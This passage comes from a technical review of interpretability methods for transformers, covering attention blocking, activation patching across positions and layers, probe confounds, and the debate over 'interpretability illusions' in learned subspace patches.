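A harder check used prompts that ask for the capital of a city's country without naming the country. Whole-state patches had shown a position where the model uses the country. Patching a learned subspace for the country at that position changed the answer 79 percentage points more often than patching a random subspace. At a later token, a probe could identify the country with 92 to 100% accuracy, but replacing the entire state there changed nothing, so that copy was unused, like A in the recompute network.

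### Relay across token positions

A later token can get information about an earlier one by attending to a summary stored at a position between them, or by attending to the earlier token directly. Attention is the only way for information to move between positions, so researchers can test these routes by blocking it. They set the attention score from one position to another to minus infinity before the model turns scores into weights. That weight becomes zero, and the remaining weights grow so that they still sum to one.

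*How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) used this method on a model that reads both images and text. The prompt names a shape, and after a colon the model gives a letter from the picture. To do this, the model must carry a pointer to the right part of the picture from the shape word to the colon.

| Blocked attention | Answers that survived |
|---|---|
| From all later tokens to the shape word | 25.3% |
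| Only from the tokens in between to the shape word | 90.6% |

The second row shows that the colon can usually get the pointer directly from the shape word. The paper concludes that the pointer also travels through the tokens in between, so each route backs up the other. The letter also has a backup route. The tokens in between get the letter from the image early on, and the colon can get it from them if its direct access to the image is blocked.

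The timing of the block affects what it can show. In *Positions Are Not Facts* (2026), the mask applies only after the model has processed the earlier text, so any summaries already formed at other positions stay intact. The same study blocks an unrelated span of equal length as a control, since losing any set of positions might disturb the model. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) blocks the attention that a new step of reasoning pays to an old one, and notes that this does not account for information passed on through the steps in between. By that measure, an old step would look unimportant if later steps had fully summarised it.

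Patching the positions in between is more direct. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) studies how models reassemble words that the tokenizer has split into several pieces. It takes pairs of inputs with the same middle pieces and copies the states at those pieces from an input where reassembly failed into one where it succeeded. Any harm must therefore come from information that those positions had collected from elsewhere in the text. Patching all the middle pieces together lowered the score for successful reassembly at the last piece by up to 9% in three-piece words and 21% in five-piece words.

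Patching one position at a time would also have underestimated the relay, because the joint loss was 1.4 times the sum of the separate losses in four-piece words and 1.6 times in five-piece words. Self-repair leads to underestimates in ablation studies in much the same way. Patching suspected routes both separately and together avoids this underestimate.

Patching the receiving position can show at which layer information arrives. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) examines small models that match closing brackets to opening ones. Restoring the closing bracket's normal state just before the second attention layer repaired none of the damage, while restoring it just after that layer repaired all of it. The information therefore reached the closing bracket's position in that layer.

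Knowing which position a head reads doesn't tell us what information it takes from there. *Characterize Then Distill* (2026) stopped single heads in Qwen3-14B from attending to an earlier mention of a related item, and found that one head affected the decision by reading that mention. Editing the mention didn't establish that the item's identity mattered, because the result could have come from general disruption of the stored text. Most of the mention's effect on the decision also came through other paths.

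### Early states in a two-stream model

In most transformers, old and new information share one stream, so it is hard to change the old part alone. *Multi-Stream Residual Computation in Diffusion Language Models* describes a two-stream model that makes this easier, because one stream keeps early states while the other changes. Like other diffusion language models, it fills in many masked words at once.

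The researchers intervened on the preserved stream at the ninth of 16 blocks and measured the increase in the loss on masked words, in nats:

| Change to the preserved stream | At masked positions | At visible positions |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced with the same position's state from the first block | +0.004 | +0.006 |
| Shuffled among positions of the same kind | +0.082 | +0.372 |
| Damage from shuffling removed by restoring each position's own first-block state | 95% | 98% |

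The replacement shows that almost nothing written to this stream after the first block matters to the later layers. The shuffling shows that the later layers do depend on the stream's contents, and that each position needs its own contents. Together, these results are good evidence of passive relay over half the network.

The stream relays mostly early information about each token. The experiments can't show whether later layers use this information as finished features or compute new features from it. In the first block, the network clearly reworks what it stores. Deleting the first attention layer's write at masked positions raised the loss from 3.20 to 8.08. Restoring that write only in the input to the next MLP layer brought the loss back to 3.29. Nearly all of the write's effect therefore passes through the MLP's computation.

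The same study traced how information moves from visible words to masked ones. The researchers masked one visible word, the source, which made the prediction of another word, the target, worse. They then restored the original state at either position and computed

recovery = (loss with source masked − loss after patch) / (loss with source masked − original loss)

| Restored state | Recovery at the second block | Recovery at the ninth block |
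|---|---|---|
| Both streams at the source | 96.2% | 51.6% |
| Evolving stream at the target | 5.9% | 88.9% |

By the ninth block, the target has already received most of the information it needs from the source. Yet the later layers can still recover about half of the loss by reading the source again. The two figures for the ninth block add up to 140.5%, so the stored summary and the original word must supply some of the same information, as in the either-route network. Both figures are averages over 179 pairs, chosen because the model predicted the target confidently and masking the source had a large effect. Weaker dependences might follow a different pattern.

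### Ingredients that move with the feature

The full test assumes that a researcher can change the feature without changing the inputs it is computed from. Shalev Merin found that this assumption can easily fail. Patching the directions for b also changed copies of the operands that had leaked into the same positions. With the copies included, the patch moved the written b in 30% of pairs and the final answer in 28 to 35%. Removing the copies' directions from the patch reduced these figures to 2% and 1 to 3%, so most of the apparent relay of b came from changing the operands.

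Such copies are hard to notice. At the last token of a word problem, ordinary probes identified a digit from the question only 12 to 27% of the time, where guessing gives 10%. Shalev Merin then removed the variation between questions by comparing prompts that were identical except for that digit, and average accuracy rose to between 79 and 88% in three of the four models. An irrelevant colour word was also detectable. Ordinary probes could therefore lead a researcher to conclude wrongly that a position no longer held information from the input.

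Removing the copies can also remove part of the feature. In five small transformers known to use an intermediate value, the test with the copies removed detected that use in only three. A negative result after this correction is therefore weak evidence of recomputation.

Even a perfectly separate patch creates a combination that never occurs in normal operation, such as A = 1 with the bits (0,1). Training did not constrain how the network handles that state. A later layer might follow the copy of A only because some directions happen to overlap, or it might cancel the mismatch through error correction. This problem can't be fully avoided, because relay and recomputation differ only in such states, but changing the copy in small steps helps. A response that begins with the first steps, while the activations are still close to normal, is better evidence than one that appears only when the copy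 and the bits fully disagree.

### Patches that wake a dormant route

Patching along a single direction can also produce what *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) calls an interpretability illusion. Researchers often find the direction by distributed alignment search, which trains it so that patching along it changes the output in the desired way. The trained direction can succeed by combining two unrelated parts. One part differs between the inputs but has no effect on later layers. The other is constant on normal inputs but would affect the output if it changed.

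Their smallest example has three hidden units, h = (x, 0, x), and the output y = 2h₂ + h₃, so y = x. The first unit is disconnected from the output, the second is dormant, and the third carries the signal. Let x be 1, and patch in values from a run with x = 5 along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2:

- The two runs differ by 4/√2 along this direction.
- The patch therefore adds 2 to each of the first two units, which changes h from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1).
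- The output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5, exactly as if the patch had changed the signal in the third unit.

Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small, in the task with John and Mary. The MLP in layer 8 lies between the inhibition heads and the name movers that receive their position signal, and earlier work had found no important role for it. The researchers patched the position signal and measured how far the logit difference between the names fell, where 100% means that it fell to zero on average:

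| Patched activation | Fall in logit difference | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

The first row suggests that the position signal bypasses the MLP in the residual stream, but someone who saw only the second row might conclude that the MLP refreshes it. Makelov and colleagues expect this problem wherever a feature bypasses an MLP this way. The MLP has 3,072 hidden units but writes into only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activity have no effect on its output, and some of them will correlate with almost any feature in the stream. The team found such directions even after replacing the MLP's weights with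 random numbers. Researchers could therefore mistake passive relay for refresh at every layer along the way.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, several of whom had developed distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). Their main objection is that plainly genuine directions also fail the test, which removes a direction's disconnected part and checks whether the effect survives. In the three-unit network, the third unit carries the signal, but its direction keeps only 20% of its effect after the removal, while the supposedly illusory direction keeps 40%. Both keep their full effect if the remainder is rescaled to length 1, as in Makelov and colleagues' code. Either way, the test can't identify the right direction in this network. But the network has a single output, so only one direction is left after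 the removal, and the result may not carry over to an MLP with a 768-dimensional output.

Wu and colleagues also dispute the evidence from GPT-2. They count a direction that flips 4.2% of predictions as a failure to find anything, and they argue that a fall in the logit difference can look large without changing any answer. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components usually share a task, so three with this much influence would be enough to flip the prediction. The reply is stronger on a second experiment, about recalled facts, because Makelov and colleagues had trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, which invites overfitting.

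The two groups agree on where the signal is. Wu and colleagues found the position signal in the residual stream after layer 8, where patching flipped about 70% of predictions, and found almost none of it in the MLP. Makelov and colleagues concede that the MLP might contain two real signals that cancel each other, though they think this is unlikely. That possibility matters little for relay, because the MLP as a whole would still pass on no useful position signal in a normal run.

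Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, turn that comparison into a general check. They prove that, for small changes, the effects of patching perpendicular parts of a state add up to the effect of patching the whole state. Patching one part can therefore have a larger effect than patching the whole only if patching the rest has the opposite effect. In six small language models, they trained directions with the usual objective of making the output follow the other input. At 16,489 of 18,221 combinations of layer and text region, the learned direction had a significantly larger effect than the whole state. At 4,300 of these, patching the whole state had no significant positive effect, even in combination with another region, though the learned direction's effect was usually small there too.

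In a movie review, patching the whole state at the verb in layer 10 of Qwen2.5-0.5B moved the answer 9% as far as replacing the entire input did. Patching only the learned direction moved it 86% as far, almost entirely by making later attention heads attend to the verb more than they normally would. This and the other cases where a direction had a larger effect than the whole state were all in the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues recommend searching instead of inside MLPs. The main cause was the training objective, which rewards any increase in the effect. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained directions to match the whole state's effect instead, most of the excess disappeared.

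Patching the whole state changes the feature and its ingredients together, so it can't replace the directional test, but it can serve as an upper limit. If patching along a feature's direction moves the later feature further than patching the whole state does, the excess is not evidence of relay. Choosing the direction without reference to the output also reduces the risk of such an excess. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that patching along the difference between the average activations of two classes of input, which requires no training, usually had about the same effect as patching the whole state.
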